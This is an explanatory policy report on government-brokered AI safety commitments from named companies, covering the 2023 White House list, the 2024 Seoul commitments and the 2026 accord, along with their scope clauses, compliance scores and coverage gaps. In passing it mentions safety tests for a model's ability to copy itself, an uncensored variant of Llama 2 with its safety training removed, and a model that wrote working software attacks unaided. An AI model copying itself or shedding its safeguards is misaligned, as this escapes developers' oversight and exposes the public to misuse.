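# Named-company AI safety commitments and the developers left outside them

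## What a named-company commitment is, and the ways a developer can be outside it

A named-company commitment is a promise about AI safety that a government obtains from particular companies and announces under their names. The first prominent one dates from July 2023, when seven American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed at the White House to test their models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft and report their limits to the public. Sixteen companies made further promises at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, and in September 2026 six companies signed a one-page accord with President Trump. Companies that agree to a commitment are its signatories, and any other company is a non-signatory with no obligations under it, whether or not anyone asked it to join.

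The commitments mostly concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable of their time, though each document defines them differently. Governments worry about these models because they might help a user break into computer systems or make a biological weapon. That danger is the same whether or not the developer has signed a commitment. A coverage gap is a risky activity that a rule or commitment is meant to cover but doesn't, and a list of named companies has one whenever it leaves out a capable developer.

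### What a voluntary commitment is in law

Legally, a voluntary commitment is close to an ordinary public statement. It carries no penalty of its own, and usually nobody is responsible for checking it. In *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out that the 2023 announcement had no terms on enforcement or compliance. The White House also set up no monitoring, so when Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed whether the signatories had kept their commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, they had to score the companies on what the companies chose to publish. The average score was 53%, and a zero on any item could mean that a company had done nothing or that it had not disclosed what it did.

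Trump called the 2026 accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), but it too creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

American lawyers have pointed to one possible exception, Section 5 of the FTC Act, which lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, act against businesses that deceive consumers. In *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, the law firm Reed Smith describes the test for deception as a material statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer.

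Another law firm's post, Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*, makes the fullest argument that this test covers the 2023 promises. Senior people from all seven companies publicly affirmed the promises at the White House, and several companies repeated them on their own websites. The FTC had already brought numerous cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow a voluntary scheme, including Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, which covered transfers of Europeans' personal data to the United States. The agency also judges a statement by the overall impression it leaves on an ordinary person, so vague drafting is only a partial defence. US states have almost identical powers. Davis Wright Tremaine took a similar but more cautious view, writing that a breach "could expose" the companies to Section 5. Furchtgott-Roth and Arner's *Artificial Intelligence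 Meets Artificial Regulation* cites a Washington Post report in which an unnamed FTC official raised the same possibility.

The argument has weaknesses, and Kelley Drye concedes some of them. Much of the text is about "developing" or "prioritizing" things, and only some promises, such as testing and public reporting, were definite enough to act on immediately. The Privacy Shield companies made false claims about what they were doing at the time, whereas most of the AI promises concerned models that did not exist yet. Most FTC privacy cases also settle, so few judges have ruled on how far the theory extends.

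The nearest thing to a test so far is probably Florida's lawsuit of June 2026 against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under the state's deceptive-practices law. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges, among other things, that they falsely claimed ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing while they undermined safety for profit. It also alleges that OpenAI gave 1% to 2% of its computing power to a team working on the control of advanced AI, after promising 20%. (The complaint dates the promise to 2022; OpenAI announced it in July 2023.) The penalty for each wilful violation can be up to $10,000. The state asked for a temporary injunction on 28 September 2026, and the case was then still pending, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer*.

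Florida does not need a White House list to bring a claim of this kind, because consumer-protection law applies to whatever a company tells the public. A developer that has made no promise cannot break one, so a cautious company lawyer has a small reason to advise against signing.

A signatory can also weaken its commitments openly. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the laboratories' voluntary commitments as failing on accountability and notes that companies revise them unilaterally. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) claims in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that each of the three leading developers walked back or worked around its own safety commitments within two years. ARI is campaigning for a federal law, so it has a motive to put this strongly. A company that announces a weaker policy before following it has probably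 deceived nobody, so FTC enforcement against deception does little to prevent open retreat.

### By name, by threshold, by activity

The main ways to define whom a rule or promise covers are by name, by threshold and by activity. Road law has examples of all three. A court can ban a particular driver by name, a bridge's weight limit applies to every vehicle above a stated weight, and a speed limit applies to anyone who drives on that road.

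The difference between a general rule and a list of names matters most when a new developer appears. A weight limit applies to a lorry that left the factory yesterday, even if nobody knows the lorry exists. A list of names doesn't cover a newcomer until someone adds it, and if the list is voluntary, the newcomer also has to agree.

Thresholds have a different problem, because the measure has to track the danger. The usual measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives several reasons for using it. For a given type of model, compute correlates strongly with capability, and it is fairly easy to define and verify. The most compute-intensive models also cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so a high threshold automatically exempts small developers.

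California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, set its threshold at 10^26 operations. That same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to put the threshold on the company. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on a defined kind of AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They call this "entity-based" regulation, though the text names no companies and would cover an unknown firm as soon as its spending passed the threshold. It also partly uses the activity method, since only spending on a certain kind of research counts, and such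 mixtures are common.

A pure activity rule covers newcomers, but it can also cover far too many people. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of HB 1709, a Texas bill under consideration until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that affect people's access to jobs, loans, insurance and similar things. On their reading, an employer who advertised a job on social media might have had to write an assessment, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the ad.

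### Five ways to be outside a list

A developer can end up outside a list of names in any of five ways.

1. It did not yet exist. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, and two partners launched the company Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, a month after the Seoul summit.
2. It existed, but nobody asked it. There is no Chinese company among the sixteen that eventually joined the White House list, and no sign that the Biden administration approached one.
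3. It was invited and declined. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which was open to every developer of such models.
4. It signed, but its models fall outside the scope clause, the sentence in a commitment that says which models it covers. Where the July 2023 text mentioned particular models, it meant only models more powerful than anything yet released, which left out GPT-4 and Claude 2.
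5. It signed and then stopped building frontier models. Inflection, one of the original seven, lost most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024 and gave up competing at the frontier.

Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company that hasn't signed refused or was never asked, because governments publish signatures but seldom invitations. But an invitation might bring in a company that was never asked, while bringing in one that refused will probably take a law.

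Companies whose models are exempt, or that no longer have frontier models, are also easy to overlook because their names stay on the list. A count of signatories therefore overstates how much the list covers. This need not do much harm, as when Inflection's staff went to Microsoft, which was also a signatory. Sutskever, however, left a signatory for a company that had signed nothing.

Whether a developer counts as outside depends on which list is used. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) records that seventeen Chinese developers made their own safety commitments in 2024, so a company can be missing from the American list but included in the Chinese one.

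### Open weights

How a developer releases its models also affects what a promise can cover. A trained model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training has adjusted until the model performs well. A developer can keep that file on its own computers and let people use the model over the internet, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The developer then sees users' requests and can refuse some of them, correct a fault for every user at once, or withdraw the model. Or it can publish the file as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter.

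Nobody can undo the publication of a model's weights. Everyone who downloads the file has a complete working copy that runs without any contact with the developer. The developer can remove the file from its own website but cannot switch off the copies. Users can train a copy further to remove its safety training, and a later correction reaches only those who choose to install it. In February 2023, Meta gave its first Llama model to approved researchers only, but within about a week a copy was on public file-sharing networks, beyond Meta's control.

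Once people download a signatory's model, the signatory no longer controls how it is used, because the people running the copies have not signed the commitment. Even if a government signs up every developer in its own country, people there can still download a model of similar ability if a foreign non-signatory publishes one.

The 2023 commitments said little about the open release of model weights. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Ee and O'Brien pointed out that the companies promised to release weights "only when intended" without explaining how they would decide. They were not surprised that the seven companies had failed to agree on open release. Meta was already publishing some of its most advanced models, while most of the other signatories were more reluctant, some citing the risk of misuse. Supporters of open release say it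 makes developers more accountable and lets many outsiders look for faults.

### Why governments began with names

In 2023 very few companies could build a frontier model, and a government could get most of the American ones into one room. In 2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan still counted only five to ten such firms in the United States, because building a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. They also expected the set of leading companies to change far more slowly than the models. That is a reason to target companies rather than models, and it also supports naming the companies for as long as the set changes slowly.

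Getting commitments from named companies was also quick. Vice President Harris met the heads of the leading laboratories in May 2023, and the White House had its commitments by 21 July. Davis Wright Tremaine expected binding requirements to take much longer, and the commitments were to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Tech Policy Press' *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* argues that voluntary promises might be the strongest step available because party politics was holding up legislation in Washington.

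The voluntary commitments needed no new law, which helped them last. The Trump administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but as Wang and colleagues note, nobody undid the commitments. According to ARI (2026), three US states had enacted statutes on safety frameworks by August 2026. These frameworks are companies' published accounts of how they will test for severe risks and what they will do if a limit is reached.

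Some critics doubt that the 2023 promises were voluntary. Furchtgott-Roth and Arner suggest, as a reasonable guess, that the White House made concessions to companies that signed and may have threatened those that hesitated. If they are right, a company that was asked to sign in 2023 and declined would have given up or risked more than it seemed.

Financial regulators had been singling out firms for decades before this. In 1984 a senior US bank regulator told Congress that the government would not let the eleven largest banks fail. Since 2011 the Financial Stability Board, an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, has published a yearly list of global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), which must hold extra capital. The banks had no choice about being listed, but risky business could still grow in firms the lists left out.

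## The White House list, July 2023 to July 2024

The White House put its list together in three rounds. Seven companies signed on 21 July 2023, and eight more followed on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple became the sixteenth and last signatory on 26 July 2024, and no company founded after the first round joined.

### How companies got onto the list

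The administration does not seem to have published criteria for choosing companies, but its earlier meetings give some idea of how the first list came about. In April 2023 Anne Neuberger, the White House's chief cyber adviser, met executives from several companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, to discuss security risks. She also urged them to consider marking AI-generated content, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*. In May Vice President Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The evening before, a senior official had described them to reporters as four companies "at the forefront of AI innovation", in the White House's *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements* (2023). The White House later hosted another meeting, on cybersecurity threats, at the four companies'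 request.

By July, Amazon, Meta and Inflection had joined them. There is no public account of who approached whom. In *Moving AI governance forward*, OpenAI described a process "coordinated by the White House", which could be true whether companies were invited or volunteered.

The day before the July announcement, reporters asked whether more companies would be added later. Officials would not confirm any additions, but one said that other companies "may choose" to join and would be welcome, according to Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023). Neither the announcement nor the text of the commitments explained how to apply. In the Michigan Public article, Victor Menaldo, a professor of political economy at the University of Washington, objected that established firms could shape such promises to suit themselves while "the newcomers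 don't have a say".

The think tank CNAS published an annotated copy of the announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), in which its researcher Tim Fist defended the short list. He wrote that the seven companies included most of the organisations with the expertise and supercomputers to build a frontier system. That was probably true in July 2023, but it doesn't answer Menaldo's complaint, which was about companies that would come later.

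A senior official told CNN that the July companies were those training large AI systems, while the second group, in September, represented a "broader swath" of the industry, including firms that sell to other businesses or do creative work (Saenz, in *White House Secures A.I. Safeguard Agreements From Eight Additional Tech Companies*). The administration thus widened the list by type of business, and some of the new signatories largely did not develop models.

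Apple signed after it launched its own AI products in June 2024. In Tech Brew's *Apple is the latest tech giant*, Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, called its signature a "natural outgrowth" of that launch. If that is how the list worked, companies joined once they were selling a prominent product, which is later than when they start training a powerful model.

The White House fact sheet that announced Apple's signature, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024), described the first fifteen signatories as "leading U.S. AI companies", although Cohere is Canadian and Stability AI is British. Their inclusion shows that the list was open to foreign firms in practice, so a rule requiring American nationality was not what kept Chinese developers off it. The administration had also consulted twenty governments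 about the commitments, including those of Canada and the United Kingdom.

### The eight commitments

The July text, published as the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, contains eight numbered commitments. Each company promised to:

1. Test its models by attacking them, a practice called red-teaming, with both its own staff and outside experts. The tests had to pay attention to weapons (biological, chemical and radiological), hacking, control of physical systems, bias, and a model's ability to copy itself.
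2. Share information with other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards, and set up or join a forum for doing so.
3. Protect unreleased model weights against hackers and disloyal staff, partly by limiting access to people whose jobs require it.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
5. Mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them.
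6. Publish a report on each significant new model, covering its capabilities, limitations and safety tests.
7. Give priority to research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Develop advanced AI for problems such as cancer and climate change, and support education about AI.

Ee and O'Brien pointed out that no commitment explains how red-teaming results should affect the decision to release a model. A company could discover that its model could help someone build a bomb, release it anyway, and still have complied with the wording of all eight commitments, although the preamble mentions a general duty to make products safe before release. The fifth commitment also leaves out text, which Caleb Withers of CNAS called a missed opportunity because the most powerful systems of the time mostly produced text.

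The third commitment covers only weights that a company has not released. The line about releasing weights "only when intended and when security risks are considered" appears in the accompanying fact sheet but not in the commitments themselves. Paul Scharre of CNAS called that line "a gaping hole". Meta released Llama 2 in the week of the announcement, and within a day someone had posted an uncensored version of one of its variants online. Fist added that many of the other commitments would be much less valuable if companies could publish frontier models openly.

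### Two scope clauses

Both versions of the text have a scope clause, which applies wherever a commitment mentions particular models. The five commitments on testing, weight security, rewards for reporting flaws, marking content and publishing reports refer to models or systems "in scope" or "within scope". The other three apply regardless of how capable a company's models are.

In July the clause limited these five commitments to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Its examples of that frontier were GPT-4, Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2. Fist pointed out that this excluded any model only as good as GPT-4 and, apparently, specialised systems without GPT-4's breadth.

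The September signatories agreed to a different clause. Under the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, it covers only models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment".

The difference is easier to see with numbers. Suppose that a single score could capture a model's overall power (neither text supplies one), and that the best model in the industry scores 100. A company whose own best model scores 70 now releases one that scores 85. Under the July clause the new model is outside, because 85 is less than 100. Under the September clause it is inside, because 85 is more than 70. Here are some other cases, with the industry's best still at 100:

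| Company's best so far | New model | July clause | September clause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 | 65 | outside | outside |
| 70 | 85 | outside | inside |
| 70 | 105 | inside | inside |
| 95 | 90 | outside | outside |
| 100 | 105 | inside | inside |

In the fourth row, the September clause covers a model at 85 from the weaker company but not one at 90 from the stronger company, although the second is presumably more dangerous. A clause that compares each company with itself tracks that company's progress but can miss how much harm a model could do.

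The clauses also differ in wording. The July examples are of "released" models, whereas the September clause refers to the best model a company has "produced". If the industry leader kept a model scoring 120 for internal use and then released one scoring 110, the release would beat everything on the market and fall inside the July clause. Read literally, the September clause would not cover it, because the company had already produced a better model. Probably nobody intended this.

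The White House does not appear to have explained the change. My best guess is that most of the September companies were behind the leaders, and the July clause would have exempted them from the five commitments until one of them overtook GPT-4.

 

The September text covers more models, but its commitments for each are weaker. It adds that companies' responsibilities differ depending on their role in building AI. Red-teaming and information sharing now have to be consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contracts, and companies need to consider the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". Neither document moves the original seven companies to the newer wording. The announcement about Apple doesn't specify which version Apple signed. For a company with no model near the frontier, the version determines whether the five commitments cover any of its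 models.

### What "current" means

Both clauses depend on the word "current", and neither explains whether it refers to the date of signing or moves forward with time.

Suppose the industry's best score rises from 100 in July 2023 to 150 two years later, and a July signatory then releases a model scoring 120. If "current" means July 2023, the clause covers the model, because it beats everything that existed then. If "current" means the time of release, the clause does not cover it, because 120 is below 150. Under the fixed date, the commitments cover more models every year, eventually including small, cheap ones that outperform GPT-4. Under the moving date, they cover only models that set a new record, so a company that stays slightly behind the leader never has a model in scope.

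The list of named models supports the fixed date, since it ties the frontier to products on sale in July 2023. The promises support it too, because guarding weights and rewarding people who report flaws are duties that continue for as long as a model is in use. If the frontier moved continuously, a model that surpassed it would become the new frontier on release, and the duties would lapse as the public started using it.

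On the other hand, the commitments had to last until regulation replaced them, which could take years. People in the field also normally use "frontier" for whatever is most advanced at the time. A compromise would be to compare each model with the frontier once, at release, and keep any duties in place afterwards. That avoids the absurd result but still leaves out every model that trails the leader.

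The July clause seems better read as referring to a fixed date. The case for that reading is weaker for the September clause, which names no models. Nobody is responsible for checking compliance, so no one has had to settle the question.

### How the signatories scored

Wang and colleagues made the first comprehensive attempt to check whether the sixteen companies had kept their promises. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on the commitments' wording. The three indicators for weight security, for example, were whether the company described its security practices for weights, had a programme for detecting insider threats, and limited access to the staff who needed it.

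The researchers then searched the material each company had published by 31 December 2024 for evidence, both by hand and with a language model. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. A company got a point when its own documents showed that it had met the indicator. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team discussed the rest.

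The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off, so it had much less time than the others.

Weight security was the weakest area, with an average of 17%. Eleven companies scored zero on it, including Meta and Nvidia. The paper's results section instead gives an average of 22.9%. The difference comes from Palantir, which gets full marks in the paper's tables and zero in its text. The 17% average matches eleven zeros, and the overall average rounds to 53% in either case.

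Some of the high scores are also less impressive than they look. The average for marking AI-generated content was 92%, but many companies scored 100% because they made no audio or image models. The eight that did make them averaged 84%. Every company scored the point for joining an information-sharing forum, because all of them belonged to a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored the point for sharing non-public information with the government itself, through agreements that gave the institute access to their models.

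The seven companies that signed in July averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues doubt that the extra two months explain the gap, since both groups had more than fifteen months before the cut-off. They suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better.

The individual scores support that suspicion. Six of the seven July companies belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers, and they averaged 74.4%. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7%, which is below the September average. The July group's advantage therefore comes from its large frontier developers, and signing early had no visible benefit for the one company outside that group. Inflection is a poor test because it had lost most of its staff by then, but it is the only one available.

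### What the scores can't show

Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a zero on another commitment may mean only that a company did not disclose what it had done. The researchers acknowledge this, and also that complete openness about security could undermine it. But they argue that each weight-security indicator had been met publicly by at least one company, so the others could probably have revealed more than they did.

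Other choices made the scores more generous. The researchers gave credit for a constructive step even if the company was also doing something that counteracted it. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its work with child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected.

The study also assessed each company on its flagship model at the end of 2024 without determining whether the scope clause the company had signed covered that model. A July signatory whose flagship trailed the frontier may therefore have lost points for not doing things it had never promised to do for that model.

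The study's biggest limitation for judging the effect of a list of names is that it has no scores for companies that didn't sign, and none from before July 2023. OpenAI's score of 83% is therefore compatible with the commitments having changed its behaviour a great deal or not at all. For instance, all sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, but they would surely have done so without a promise to the president, because companies like to advertise what their products can do.

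There are hints that the commitments had some effect. An official told reporters in July 2023 that certain commitments would change the status quo for the companies, though FedScoop did not report which ones. Five days after the announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, the sort of body the second commitment calls for. They must have been planning it for longer than five days, so the promise may have prompted the forum, or the companies may have promised something they already intended to do.

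A better test would score developers outside the list, such as Mistral and xAI, on the same 30 indicators, along with the signatories' documents from before they signed. If the signatories had improved more than the others, that would be decent evidence that the list had an effect. Even then, the companies willing to sign may be the ones that were already planning to improve.

### After the change of administration

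The voluntary commitments stayed in place when President Trump took office in January 2025. By their own terms, they end only when regulations cover substantially the same issues. The text doesn't specify federal regulations, so a company could argue that state laws on frontier AI have already ended some of its promises, though no state law seems to cover all eight commitments.

In March 2025 People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had discovered that Anthropic had deleted the 2023 commitments from its website. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, responded that the company still intended to honour them. Later that year Wang and colleagues praised Anthropic for keeping a web page that matched its commitments to its actions, and thought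 other companies could do the same.

Anthropic still maintains such a page, *Voluntary Commitments*. The version updated on 23 July 2026 describes the company's practices and lists the related pledges under each. It cites the Seoul commitments, the G7's code of conduct and a 2024 White House pledge on image-based sexual abuse, but not the 2023 commitments. The practices largely overlap with what Anthropic promised in 2023, including outside testing and rewards for reporting flaws, so its conduct may not have changed much. The company has a separate framework for complying with California's frontier AI law.

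The Trump administration used the same method in August 2026, when it called OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to the White House, where they agreed to a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models. This time the administration did not publish the terms, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*.

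## The Seoul list, May 2024 to 2026

On 21 May 2024, the first day of an AI summit in Seoul, the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced that they had obtained the next set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, from sixteen organisations. Britain had hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park six months earlier. Nine of the organisations were already on the White House list: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were xAI from the United States, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu (now also known as Z.ai) from China.

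The UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) described the sixteen signatories as "the most significant AI technology companies around the world". This was an exaggeration because Alibaba, the Chinese developer of the Qwen models, was missing. But Zhipu's signature was a real change from the White House list, which had no Chinese company. Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025: Magic and NVIDIA from the United States, and MiniMax and 01.AI from China. That made twenty signatories, of which eleven are American and three Chinese.

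The Seoul AI Business Pledge, from the same month, has a similar name but a different list of fourteen companies. The Korea Times (2024) names LG AI Research, SK Telecom, KT, Kakao, Adobe and Salesforce among them, and none of those six is on the frontier list. The pledge covers responsible development in general, including watermarks on AI-generated content. Its signatories agreed to share good practice on safety frameworks, a much weaker commitment than agreeing to write one.

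### The eight undertakings

AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, has the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The text begins with a promise to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in France. Paragraphs I to VIII then set out what the signatories will do.

The first four paragraphs describe a procedure. Under paragraph I, a company assesses the risks of its frontier models throughout their life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Under II, it sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and monitors how close its models are to them. Under III, it explains how it will choose and apply safeguards, such as changing a model's behaviour or protecting unreleased weights.

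Under Paragraph IV, a company may continue to develop and release a model that reaches a threshold only if it judges that the risk remaining after safeguards stays below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve that, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, quotes one of Anthropic's thresholds in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025): a model that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If tests show that a new model can do this, the company might add filters that block such requests, then pay experts to try to get round them. If the filters hold, the remaining risk is low enough for release; otherwise, the company has to hold the model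 back until it finds better safeguards.

Each company chooses its own thresholds, so the promise to stop is only as strict as the company makes it. Companies must still explain how they set their thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations, and it "should be possible" to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. But no outside body approves the thresholds or decides when a model has crossed one.

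The other four paragraphs are looser. Companies commit to keep investing in their ability to carry out the first four (V) and to assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources internally (VI). They also promise public transparency, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit" (VII), and each company makes that judgement for itself. Finally, they agree to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess their models (VIII), so a company could comply by announcing that no outsiders are involved.

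Before the numbered paragraphs, the signatories also affirm a list of "current best practices" that closely follows the eight White House commitments, from red-teaming to research on the world's greatest challenges. Mistral, Zhipu and the other signatories that had never joined the White House commitments thereby accepted most of what the Biden administration had asked of American companies.

### Frontier models, relative to everyone else's

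All of these undertakings apply only to frontier AI, which the text defines as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". This definition is slightly wider than the White House's July 2023 clause because it also covers models that only equal the best in the world.

A signatory that always stays slightly behind the leaders, though, still has no frontier models, so it has no obligations under paragraphs I to IV for anything it releases. Brian Tse, the head of the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, read the text differently. In the British press release, he welcomed the commitments for holding developers accountable for "their most powerful systems". That would be a wider rule, because every developer has a most powerful system but few have one that matches the world's best.

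But a model's danger doesn't depend on how it ranks against other models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and wrote working attacks on them without human guidance. Some runs cost less than $50. If a signatory built an equally capable model a year later, when the leaders had moved on to something stronger, the Seoul definition would leave it out, even though it could do everything that alarmed governments in 2026.

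The thresholds in paragraph II would cover such a model if they applied to it, since most companies define them by what a model can do. But the definition of which models the commitments apply to changes over time, while the thresholds stay fixed.

The definition also doesn't specify whether "the most advanced models" include unreleased ones. Anthropic kept Mythos from the general public, and if Mythos nonetheless set the standard, perhaps only one or two companies had any frontier models at the time. The duty to test is circular, because it applies only if a model matches the leaders, and a company has to test the model to find that out. For assessments before training, the company has to guess whether the model will match them.

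The phrase "the most advanced models" could also be read more loosely. It is plural, so a sensible official might treat any model in the same general class as a match. Cohere, Naver and G42 trail the leaders, yet all three published frameworks, as if the commitments covered them.

It is less clear whether a company without frontier models must publish a framework. Signatories promised to develop frontier models responsibly and to "demonstrate how they have achieved this" by publishing a framework, so a company with no such models could argue that it has nothing to demonstrate. But the UK government announced that the companies would "each publish safety frameworks", so it presumably expected all sixteen to do so. METR has drafted a sample framework for "pre-frontier" AI that such a company could adapt.

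### Home governments

The text defines a company's home government as the government of the country where it is headquartered. Companies should consider that government's evaluations of their models, seek its views on thresholds and give it details that are too sensitive to publish. The text qualifies all three with "as appropriate". Thresholds should also be consistent with any relevant treaties the home government has joined, presumably including the ban on biological weapons.

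On this definition, Britain is the home government of none of the twenty companies. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American. South Korea is the home government of Naver and Samsung. The two governments that collected the promises therefore gained no special access to the other eighteen signatories. Under the text, if OpenAI discovered that a model could help someone make a nerve agent, it would go to the US government, and Zhipu would go to the Chinese government. Neither government would have to tell anyone else, even if people all over the world were using the model.

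This was probably the only way to include companies from rival countries. It is hard to imagine Zhipu agreeing to send its most sensitive test results to London, or OpenAI agreeing to send its own to Beijing. The drawback is that the list's members come from different countries but do not share such results across borders.

Even the duty towards the home government is weak in practice. When the Future of Life Institute surveyed companies for its 2026 index, OpenAI replied that it had no written requirement to notify any external body of serious incidents. Anthropic had reporting procedures, but wrote them to comply with laws in California and the European Union.

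### Who published a framework

The deadline was the Paris AI Action Summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. Shortly afterwards The Midas Project (2025), the group that had noticed Anthropic's deleted web page, reported that most of the original sixteen companies, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fully met the promise. Meeting every part of it is a stricter test than publishing something, and Meta and xAI did eventually publish full frameworks.

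By December 2025, METR had counted twelve frameworks, all from signatories. The companies varied widely in how much of paragraphs II and IV they had put into writing. The table shows which frameworks contained thresholds for dangerous capabilities, conditions for halting a release and conditions for halting development.

| Company | Thresholds | Halting release | Halting development |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
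| Anthropic | yes | yes | yes |
| OpenAI | yes | yes | yes |
| Google DeepMind | yes | yes | yes |
| Meta | yes | yes | yes |
| Microsoft | yes | yes | yes |
| G42 | yes | yes | yes |
| Amazon | yes | yes | no |
| xAI | yes | yes | no |
| Magic | yes | no | yes |
| Naver | no | yes | no |
| NVIDIA | no | no | yes |
| Cohere | no | no | no |

Only six of the twenty signatories had a framework with all three elements. Cohere's framework mostly covers malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. These are serious problems, but most are not the catastrophic risks the Seoul text was about.

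A yes in the table also means only that a company's policy contains the relevant language. METR credits xAI with conditions for halting a release, for example, but the Future of Life Institute concluded in 2026 that xAI had no procedure linking a breached threshold to the decision to release a model. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the same twelve companies and found their commitments so vague that it was often hard to tell whether a company had kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice found among its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median.

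The eight signatories without a framework were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices, but neither document met the commitment. All three Chinese signatories were among the eight, but the other five were from elsewhere, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out.

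Some companies had better excuses than others for not publishing a framework. MiniMax and 01.AI joined only three days before the deadline, though that doesn't explain the ten months that followed without one. Inflection had stopped competing at the frontier. When the Future of Life Institute gave Mistral a failing grade in July 2026, Mistral replied that its models are open-weight, so its business customers can build in the safety controls they need. It also warned against a few companies deciding "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone (quoted in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). That is a reasonable argument for publishing weights but a poor reason for not publishing a framework, since Meta wrote one while it was a leading publisher of open-weight models.

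There is little sign that the count has risen since. The Future of Life Institute, using evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that Mistral and Zhipu still had no published framework. Its index doesn't cover the other six. The institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) had recorded Zhipu's framework as published and partly implemented, but METR's list from about the same time matches the later finding. Twelve is therefore the best available figure, and at least two companies still had no published framework more than a year after the deadline.

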